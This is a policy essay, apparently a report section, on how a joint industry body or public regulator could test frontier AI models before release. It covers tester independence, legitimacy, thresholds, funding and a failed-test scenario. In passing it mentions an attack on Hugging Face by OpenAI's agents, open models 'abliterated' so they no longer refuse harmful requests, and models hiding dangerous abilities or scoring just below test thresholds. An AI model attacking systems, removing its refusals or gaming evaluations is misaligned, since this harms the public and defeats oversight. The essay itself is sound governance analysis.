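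The tester should commit to publishing the results, whatever they are, before seeing any scores. Publishing every result would have exposed some of the problems at Chatbot Arena, where developers could drop the versions that did badly. The tester can still leave out details that would help an attacker, as GAO did with its prompts. The public testers in AISI's network want methods open enough for others to repeat, but have not agreed on what to withhold. If testing is voluntary, a developer expecting a bad result may refuse the test, so a firm promise to publish works best when the law requires developers to give testers access.

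A second body can repeat some of the tests, as Epoch did with o3. This takes time and shows a developer's secrets to more people, but the second body need not repeat everything. It can choose a fifth of the tests at random, so that the first tester cannot know which results will be checked. If the first tester has been too generous in ten tests, there is an 89% chance that the second body will repeat at least one of them.

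Accreditation would let an outside organisation check that testers have the skills and independence they claim, and withdraw approval from those that do not. If the requirements are too expensive to meet, only a few testers will qualify, and developers with seats on the accrediting body could end up choosing their own testers. Accreditation also does little if a developer can still pick a lenient tester from the approved list.

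An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Rechecking is also harder for an AI model than for a chimney if the developer has since updated the model, so an AI tester would need to keep a copy of the exact version it tested.

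## Who is left out, and what makes such a body legitimate?

A body can test honestly and still lack the right to set rules for others. A small developer may accept that a test is accurate but object that its competitors chose what to test. A country may object that nobody consulted it, even though its hospitals use the model being tested.

### Participation, results and procedure

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons to accept a public decision. A decision has input legitimacy if it reflects the wishes of the people it binds, usually because they voted or took part. It has output legitimacy if it solves their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the European Union, added "throughput" legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output. A decision has throughput legitimacy if the people making it answer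 for what they do, work in the open and listen to those affected.

Schmidt argued that good results and broad participation can each partly make up for a lack of the other, but that a fair procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. A corrupt or biased procedure, however, discredits both.

Airline safety improved while the industry's safety team, CAST, was at work, though nobody knows how much of the improvement it caused. Participation in CAST was limited, with seats for pilots and air traffic controllers but none for passengers. The National Fire Protection Association had the opposite problem in 1980. Its annual meeting was open to new members, and steel companies brought in enough of them to vote down a product that the technical panel had accepted.

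SAFA, as reported, would have little input legitimacy, because only three companies are planning it. It would have to earn acceptance through results, but its main result would be preventing disasters, and it is hard to count disasters that did not happen. For its first few years, outsiders could judge it only by who took part and how it reached its decisions.

### The charge of a cartel

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, chief executive Aidan Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few Silicon Valley companies writing them for the whole world while asking for relief from competition law. He made this accusation the day after Amodei called for slower development.

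Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the SEC recognised three credit-rating agencies for use in its capital rules, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. The agencies earned fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985, European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were complex and dangerous, so manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

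The rating agencies did not compete with the companies they rated, so their case is a better warning about paid auditors than about developers judging their rivals. The carmakers' case is closer to SAFA's because they used a safety argument to control other businesses, and AI developers might do the same if they decided which companies could host or adapt a model.

"Cartel" is still too strong a word for a shared test, though it fits a joint slowdown better. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told the US antitrust agencies that cooperation between competitors is not harmful in itself. It argued that the harm depends on whether they use it to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude others or suppress innovation.

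Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere sells AI to governments and companies that want to depend less on the leading American AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Cohere agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, in a deal that would value the combined company at around $20 billion. Gomez objects to letting the largest companies decide, but his alternative still leaves room for developers. In *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report his view that solutions will come from the public and government "in consultation with industry".

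### Who can afford the rules?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. On 30 November he called Amodei's latest proposals regulatory capture. The proposals included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Sacks objected that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies with many small custom models cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

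In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Mark Zuckerberg conceded that a company as large as Facebook "inherently just has the resources" to comply, while a new one might struggle (Reason, *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, 2026).

The usual reply is that the rules would cover only the most capable models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei addressed his principles to companies at or near the frontier. A year earlier, his co-founder Jack Clark argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

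Sacks doubts that the threshold would do this. In October he complained about a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. The leading models use roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". On those ideas, the two sides disagree mostly about where to set the threshold.

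The line matters because the same compliance costs weigh more heavily on a developer training a smaller model. For a rough estimate, suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁵ calculations would then take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million, while training one with 10²⁷ would cost $1.4 billion. Compliance costs of $5 million would add more than a third to the first bill and less than half a percent to the second.

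A fixed line also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Lawmakers could raise it as the largest models grow, but a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. A line based on revenue would protect startups better. California's 2025 transparency law, which Anthropic supported, combines the two approaches and reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and an exemption based on company size would leave some of these uncovered.

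### Sincere and self-interested

In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Tom's Hardware), Max von Thun warns against letting the leading AI companies form a "safety cartel". Von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He accepts that many people at these companies genuinely hold their views about safety, but points out that the companies are spending huge sums, are seeking money from public investors and have little to stop customers from switching to cheaper models.

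Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for a slowdown suspicious because Chinese models were undercutting American ones on price. She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". The timing alone is not enough to tell which matters more, since the calls also followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A more useful test is whether a rule would still make sense if a company with no commercial interest in it had proposed it.

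Other critics object more to voluntary rules than to the companies' motives. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that a rule companies may ignore is "only a suggestion, not a standard". It proposes keeping companies in the process, adding civil society groups, putting governments in charge and making the resulting standards enforceable. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and protect competition and data.

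Developers can fairly reply that a body that leaves them out loses their knowledge, but it can question them without giving them votes, as the NACA did with aircraft makers between the wars. Von Thun points to the EU's AI Act as a better approach, and the Act's Code of Practice drew on developers' knowledge in the same way.

### Developers of open models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and adapt it to their work. Customers often pay less to use such a model. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a clash in Washington over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. SAFA's three planned founders have a stake in the answer because they all sell access to their best models, though Google and OpenAI have also released some open ones.

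A standard can exclude open models without mentioning them. For example, it might require every developer to watch for misuse and cut off dangerous users. A developer can do this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if the model is already on thousands of other people's computers, so the requirement amounts to a ban on publishing the model. An open-model developer on the committee would probably be the first to notice this. A ban might be right for a very dangerous model, but the people proposing it should have to defend it as a ban.

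Such a developer would also have a weakness to defend. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards. Users can remove those safeguards from open models. Tom's Hardware describes "abliterated" versions, which other people have altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. Supporters say these help security researchers, but Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, thinks the potential harm outweighs that benefit. A fair test of an open model would therefore measure what it can do with its refusals removed, which could be harder to pass than the test for a closed model.

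Leaving open-model developers out also makes the rules less effective. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If so, a rule that keeps a dangerous ability out of closed models may delay its spread by only a few months. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, has a reason to see the gap as small, but even a one-year gap would leave the same problem. Many of the strongest open models come from China, whose developers have little reason to obey an American body that gives them no say.

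### Countries without a frontier developer

At the G7 summit in June 2026, Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Other countries saw that same month what American control could mean. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. A foreign bank that had built its fraud checks on one of those models would have had no say in either decision.

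A large market gives a government some influence even if the main developers are elsewhere. The EU has 450 million people, and its AI Act requires American companies to evaluate their most capable models and report serious incidents there. A country of five million could make the same demands, but a developer might stop selling to it. Smaller countries can gain influence by acting together. Canada and Germany have signed a joint declaration on AI, according to Fortune.

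Brookings suggests the Financial Action Task Force as a model for enforcement. The G7 set it up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that do not comply risk being shut out of financial markets. The task force shows that a small group of governments can get many countries outside the group to follow its standards. The precedent is less attractive to a country that would have to follow rules it had not helped to write. A body can admit such countries later, as the international council on drug testing did, though the council took decades to do so.

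Wider membership could also improve the tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili, and a tester who speaks only English would miss this. Officials from countries without a frontier developer have no such company to protect, although some will have other interests, such as keeping a promise of cheap AI to voters or getting an American company to build a data centre.

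### People who cannot afford to attend

Serving on a committee takes time, even when seats are formally open to everyone. An expert who serves one day a week for two years spends about 90 working days on it, before any travel. A large developer can make this part of an employee's job, but a tenants' group might have to take the time away from helping tenants. This is probably one reason why only about a tenth of the JTC 21 members whom Corporate Europe Observatory could identify came from civil society.

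Some of the people most affected do not know that they have an interest. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, let alone that a committee is deciding how to test such software. Someone else has to speak for her, and she has no say in who does, so paying consumer groups and trade unions to attend improves participation but does not make it democratic.

Public members also need funding. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors and states that donations do not influence its authors. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, the non-profit tester, claiming it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". His post gave no details to support this. Even an unfair suspicion can weaken a public member's authority, so these members need to disclose their funding as fully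 as the developers do.

### The right to read the rules

People who cannot attend meetings can still check the resulting standards if they can get copies. Standards organisations usually claim copyright in their documents and sell them, even when a law relies on the contents. Two rulings by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, have weakened that practice.

The first, *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), arose from cracks in a Dublin youth centre, which the builder blamed on a supplier's crushed stone. The stone contained a mineral that swells. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret the European standard for the stone, which a private organisation had written. The court held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. The European Commission had requested the standard and published a reference to it in the Official Journal,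 and products that met it were presumed to meet EU legal requirements.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards organisation's commercial interests, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires and check whether a product complies. It did not decide whether such standards can be protected by copyright.

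The 2024 ruling should let a rejected job applicant ask the Commission for EN 18286, the first standard under the AI Act, and compare it with what the employer's supplier did. But it would not give her access to earlier drafts or their authors' names, because the court's reasoning depends on a finished standard having legal effect. SAFA's standards would have legal effect only if a legislature or agency adopted them.

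Free access may also make a standards organisation rely more on its members' fees, and so on the companies that can pay them, because it would sell fewer documents. A right to read AI standards would need an exception for held-out test questions, but the public could still see what a test measures, how the tester scores it and what counts as a pass.

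## How should a joint body for frontier AI be designed?

Most published designs for a frontier AI body would have outsiders test the most capable models before release. They differ on who should sit on the body, who should pay for it and whether it could block a release. OpenAI proposed a government tester without that power. Six weeks later, in July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all proposed bodies that could limit access to models that were too dangerous, which fits OpenAI's proposal poorly.

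### How SAFA lost its federal overseer

The body Hassabis proposed in July would resemble FINRA and be overseen by a federal agency. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis does not say whether frontier developers would have seats, how the board would vote or how a developer could appeal. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, whether open or closed and wherever it came from. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year.

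Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Officials drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

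The three companies first asked for supervision, which weakens the charge that they planned SAFA to escape it. But this history also means they may write the first draft of whatever a public body later adopts.

SAFA would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises. According to 李, candidates for its leadership included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Christiano would have ties to both a founding member and the government's tester, and Barnes might help write the rules for certifying organisations like hers. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

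A news aggregator's claim in October that SAFA had already launched remains unconfirmed.

### Designs built around a public agency

Before the SAFA plan became public, OpenAI had proposed building up CAISI instead. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI permanent by law and, once CAISI had enough staff, require the most capable models to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also asks Congress to fund CAISI properly, but if Congress did not, developers would benefit from CAISI's lack of resources.

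OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI specifies this override in far more detail than the measurement methods or thresholds. The override matters for regulatory capture because a strict state law can protect the public if a federal body becomes too lenient. By September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was asking the government for formal safety standards and a regulatory body, ETV Bharat reports.

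Amodei wants a stronger agency. Under the principles he published on 30 November, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use, subject to "a defined administrative process", according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary. An authority could also extend the proposed wait before a new model helps build the next one, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes passages showing that Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they had complied with the legislation.

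A joint body has good reason to cover training and internal use. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, happened while companies were developing and testing unreleased models. A test just before release would have come too late. Hassabis's proposed test and OpenAI's main one would both take place just before release, although OpenAI would add periodic outside assessments of internal use.

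Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has published the most detailed plan for a statutory regulator. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, each developer would publish a safety framework, and the regulator would set minimum standards for those frameworks. Government examiners would test models and inspect developers' practices. The regulator could change the technical requirements as the science improved, but could not lower the margin of safety. Officials would also make the decisions at Australia's planned regulator, though the government has left many details to consultation.

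Two groups of researchers would keep a joint body but change it. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, would split the work into writing safety specifications, building shared testing tools and running the tests, each with different funding. Brookings wants governments to oversee the process and make the results enforceable. It cites the Basel Committee, an international group whose capital standards for banks take effect through national regulators. An AI body could similarly write standards without having to punish its own members.

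Some politicians think better testing is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

In the table, a dash marks a point that the proposal, or the reporting on it, leaves open.

| Proposal | Seats | Votes | Funding | Testing | Power over release | Appeal | Public oversight |
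|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Independent experts, open-source representatives; developers unclear | – | Mostly industry | The body, with federal agencies | None at first; later, models must pass for US release | – | Federal |
| White House draft | – | – | – | – | – | – | Reportedly on FINRA's model |
| SAFA | – | – | – | Undecided | None reported | – | None |
| OpenAI | None; CAISI is an agency | Officials decide on advice | Congress | CAISI, plus certified assessors | Recommendations only | – | Commerce Department |
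| Amodei | – | – | – | Agencies or licensed testers | Government can block | Administrative process | Government |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Include allied governments and public interest groups | – | Industry pays for tools, not specifications | Public interest institutions | – | – | – |
| Brookings | Companies, civil society, governments | – | – | – | Enforceable, but means unclear | – | Governments |
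| ARI | None; developers give input | Officials decide | Public money; developers' fees for private examiners | Government, later with accredited examiners | Government can halt | Courts | Regulator, courts, Congress's auditor |
| Australia | None; developers consulted | Officials decide | – | Independent evaluation | Penalties; power to block unclear | – | Government |

None of the proposals for a joint body explains how its members would vote, although the voting rules would largely determine how much power developers have. Only ARI describes an appeals process in any detail, and without one a developer could lose months of sales because of a faulty test.

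### Votes or advice for developers

The best theoretical argument for giving developers votes comes from Crawford and Sobel's model, in which letting a slightly biased adviser decide can work better than listening to its advice. Votes might also persuade developers to take part while participation is voluntary.

But an agency cannot reliably tell whether the bias is small, and developers would tend to vote the same way on thresholds. ARI would let developers contribute to standards but have the regulator write them. The council on drug testing shows that companies will take part even when only regulators can vote to adopt a guideline, though drug companies need those regulators' approval to sell their products.

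A joint body could try to divide decisions among its members. Developers would vote on how to run a test, and members without a stake in the industry would decide what result is too dangerous. But a technical choice, such as how many attempts a model gets, can determine the result, so the independent members would need the right to take over any question that could change who passes.

### A fixed levy or voluntary fees

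Voluntary fees can start at once, which is their main attraction. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could fund SAFA next month without waiting for Congress, and could pay more if testing became more expensive. A levy needs a law, and Congress might set the rate too low or fail to update it.

If fees are voluntary, a member that dislikes a test result can stop paying. Suppose five developers fund the body with $20 million a year each, and one leaves after its model fails a test. The body would lose a fifth of its income. Its managers would know this before they announced the result, which could make them reluctant to report a failure. Under a compulsory levy, the developer would have to keep paying.

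Nguyen and colleagues suggest a single contract for bodies that must start without a law. Developers would commit both money and access to their models for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Access needs this protection as much as money does. thezvi claims that developers have not given embedded evaluators all the employee-like access they promised in September, partly to protect their intellectual property.

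Nguyen and colleagues would also not let industry fund the writing of specifications. This would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but the money would have to come from elsewhere, most naturally from taxpayers. CAISI's small budget suggests that public funding may be limited.

To keep private examiners independent, ARI proposes passing examination fees through a fund run by the regulator and capping the share of an examiner's revenue that can come from one developer. It says the cap should depend on the size of the market. If only five developers need examinations and an examiner works equally for all of them, each provides 20% of the examiner's income from examinations. A 15% cap would then force the examiner to find other business or close.

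### Permanent staff or borrowed engineers

Engineers on loan know how developers build and test models now. A permanent tester who left a developer three years ago may not know to look for a new method of hiding a dangerous ability. Borrowing engineers is also faster than training them, and the body would need experts from its first day.

However, engineers borrowed from AI companies expect to return to them. They may hesitate to fail a model built by people who will soon decide on their promotion, and they may go back with knowledge of a competitor's unreleased product. There were similar concerns about the dollar-a-year men.

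OpenAI proposes temporary "tours of duty" in government, along with faster hiring and competitive pay. Its blueprint leaves out whether engineers on these tours must resign from the developer or can keep their salary and shares, which is an important omission. If the government offers competitive pay, it has less reason to let the developer keep paying them.

Nguyen and colleagues propose using developers' engineers to build shared testing tools, and making evaluation a separate profession with scholarships and stable careers. This division is sensible because everyone who uses a tool can check it, while outsiders would find it much harder to check a judgement about an unreleased model. The division would leave the body short of expert testers for its first few years. During that time, it could also borrow engineers to run tests if it set a leaving date for each, kept them away from the models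 of their employers' direct competitors, and paired them with permanent staff learning the work.

### Who decides which developers are covered?

A technical body can update its definition of a frontier model faster than a legislature can. It can also base the definition on what a model does, which is more directly related to the danger than the amount of computing used to train it. These are good reasons to let the body set the threshold for frontier models, as Hassabis proposes.

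The members would then decide which of their competitors had to take the test. They could set the qualifying score low enough to burden small developers, or choose benchmarks that missed a dangerous ability of their own models. 李 writes that under the plans reported in September, SAFA's first round of evaluations would not cover Meta and many open-source developers. This would spare them the cost, but it could also lead customers to think that only the founders' models meet a safety standard. A developer could also avoid the rules by training its model to score just below the qualifying score on a benchmark.

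ARI would write the first threshold into law and have the regulator adjust it. A developer would be covered if it had trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, training one such model costs roughly $140 million, so the spending condition currently makes little difference. If computing became ten times cheaper, a startup could train the same model for $14 million and remain exempt.

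That would protect startups, but it would also exempt a model that might be as dangerous as those now covered. ARI expects the regulator, with CAISI's help, to move to a definition based on capabilities. Developers could supply the measurements for that definition, but the final choice should belong to someone who does not compete with the companies it would cover.

### Publishing dissent

None of the proposals in the table specifies whether a member who loses a vote could publish their reasons for dissenting. If the body published dissents, outsiders could see when a majority of developers had overruled a safety expert, and journalists and legislators would know what to investigate. Knowing that dissents would be published might also make the majority more careful. Nasdaq's dealers, by contrast, kept their convention going for years while their association treated complaints about it as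 an internal matter.

The best argument for secrecy comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which kept members' remarks confidential to encourage openness. A developer that expected every disagreement to appear in the press might send a lawyer instead of an engineer. A competitor could also misuse a published dissent to hint that a rival's new model was unsafe just as it went on sale.

The body could publish the reasons for a dissent but not the discussion that preceded it. It could name the dissenter's employer, so that readers could allow for a commercial motive, and leave out details that would help an attacker. An agency would receive the full version. Under a related proposal from ARI, if two examiners reach markedly different conclusions about the same developer, the regulator reviews the difference, and an examiner who acted in bad faith can lose its accreditation. This catches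 a lenient examiner even if nobody is willing to complain.

### Time limits on members and on the body

Fixed terms prevent a member from spending ten years among the same company representatives and coming to share their view of what is reasonable. They also bring in people with recent experience. But frequent turnover can leave the public members less informed than the developers' representatives, whose employers keep records and can brief each new appointee. A member who expects to leave in two years may also be thinking about their next job. Longer terms that cannot be renewed, with only a few members leaving each year, would reduce both problems. A ban on working for a developer soon after leaving would also help.

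ARI would also end the whole regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with a review by the Government Accountability Office before the deadline. An end date forces lawmakers to ask whether the body still works. In the 1950s, the government asked that question too late about its unpaid executives. Nine years may be too long, since ChatGPT has been out for less than half that time.

The argument against an end date is that companies can benefit from a lapse. A developer that disliked the rules would only need to keep Congress from renewing them, which is usually easier than getting a law repealed. Congress has already had trouble renewing the 2015 protection for sharing information about cyber threats.

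Lawmakers could avoid this risk by setting an end date for the developers' privileges instead of for the body. For example, any votes held by developers could expire after three years unless an independent review found that the body still needed them. The tests and the duty to take them would continue. If Congress did nothing, the body would become more independent. This would also hold Hassabis to his plan for the body to eventually stop needing developers' help with its tests.

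### A failed test a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Monday. Today a tester finds that the model can break into a simulated hospital network and shut it down, which puts it above the agreed danger threshold. The developer says its latest safeguards will stop customers from using this ability, but the tester doubts it.

In the voluntary phase of Hassabis's proposed body, the developer would have shared the model up to 30 days before release, so the body might have had it for about three weeks. The body's staff would learn the test result, as would any federal agency or national laboratory that had helped with the test. Hassabis does not say whether the board would be told. This matters because some of its open-source representatives might work for competitors.

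Hassabis gives neither the body nor its federal overseer the power to stop a release in this phase, so the developer would decide whether to go ahead. If it refused to wait, the model would go on sale on Monday unless the government used another law, as it did in June with export controls against Anthropic. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the government settled that case, and a similar one with OpenAI, through informal negotiations, which are an unreliable way to settle a dispute about a hospital's safety.

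Once passing became compulsory, the body's decision would keep the model off the American market. The developer could still use the model internally, and the plan would not prevent a release abroad. The developer would probably ask the supervising agency to overrule the body, but Hassabis does not say whether the agency could.

American courts would probably insist on some government review of the body's decisions, and the timing of that review would be difficult. In *Alpine*, the court let the brokerage stay in business until the SEC had reviewed its expulsion. If a court did the same for an AI developer, customers would get its model while officials were still deciding whether it was dangerous. Congress could instead keep the model off the market during the review and require a decision within, say, two weeks.

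Under SAFA as reported, who learned of a failed test would depend on who ran it. If an outside tester ran it under SAFA's standards, the tester and the developer would know, but SAFA might not unless its rules for reporting incidents also covered failed tests. CAISI would know if it had run the test or if the developer chose to tell it.

If SAFA passed the result to its members, the developer's closest competitors would learn that its launch might be delayed, and could bring their own launches forward. They might also be reluctant to insist on a delay, because one of their own models could fail next month.

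The developer would again decide, and as far as has been reported, no one in SAFA could overrule it. SAFA could perhaps withhold a certificate or expel the developer, but reports do not describe either penalty. Its members could try to pressure the developer themselves, for example by agreeing not to rent it computing power, but they would risk an antitrust claim like the one Radiant Burners brought.

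Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, compares independent monitors of an AI developer with bank regulators. Regulators can change what a bank does because the government can impose serious penalties, but the monitors have no such backing. SAFA would also lack it, so if the developer refused to delay, SAFA's best hope would be that customers heard about the test and stayed away.

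Under ARI's plan for a statutory regulator, government examiners would learn of the result directly or from an accredited examiner. Competitors would have no seat on the regulator that would let them see it. The developer would already have had to publish a safety framework stating which test results would make it stop, so the regulator would first compare the result with that commitment. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the plan would halt the release until they resolved the dispute.

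If the developer refused, a senior official could issue an emergency order. It would take effect immediately and last 72 hours, so an order issued today would expire on Thursday, four days before the release. To extend it, the government would have to apply to a court before then. The order would stay in force while the court heard the case on a fast schedule, but would lapse if the court had not ruled within a fixed period.

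The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A successful attack on a simulated network, together with evidence that testers could get around the safeguards, might be enough. If the testers had not yet tried the latest safeguards, the developer would have a reasonable defence, and the government would have only a few days to prepare its case. Either side could appeal the court's ruling.

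ARI would also let the government recall a model after release. This could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but it would do little once thousands of people had downloaded an open-weight model, so the last chance to act on such a model may be before its release.

Even the statutory design works only if officials are willing to use it. An administration that wanted American companies to release models quickly could decline to issue the order, and other members of the public would have no vote to force it. The regulator could still penalise the developer for breaking its safety framework, but only after customers had the model.
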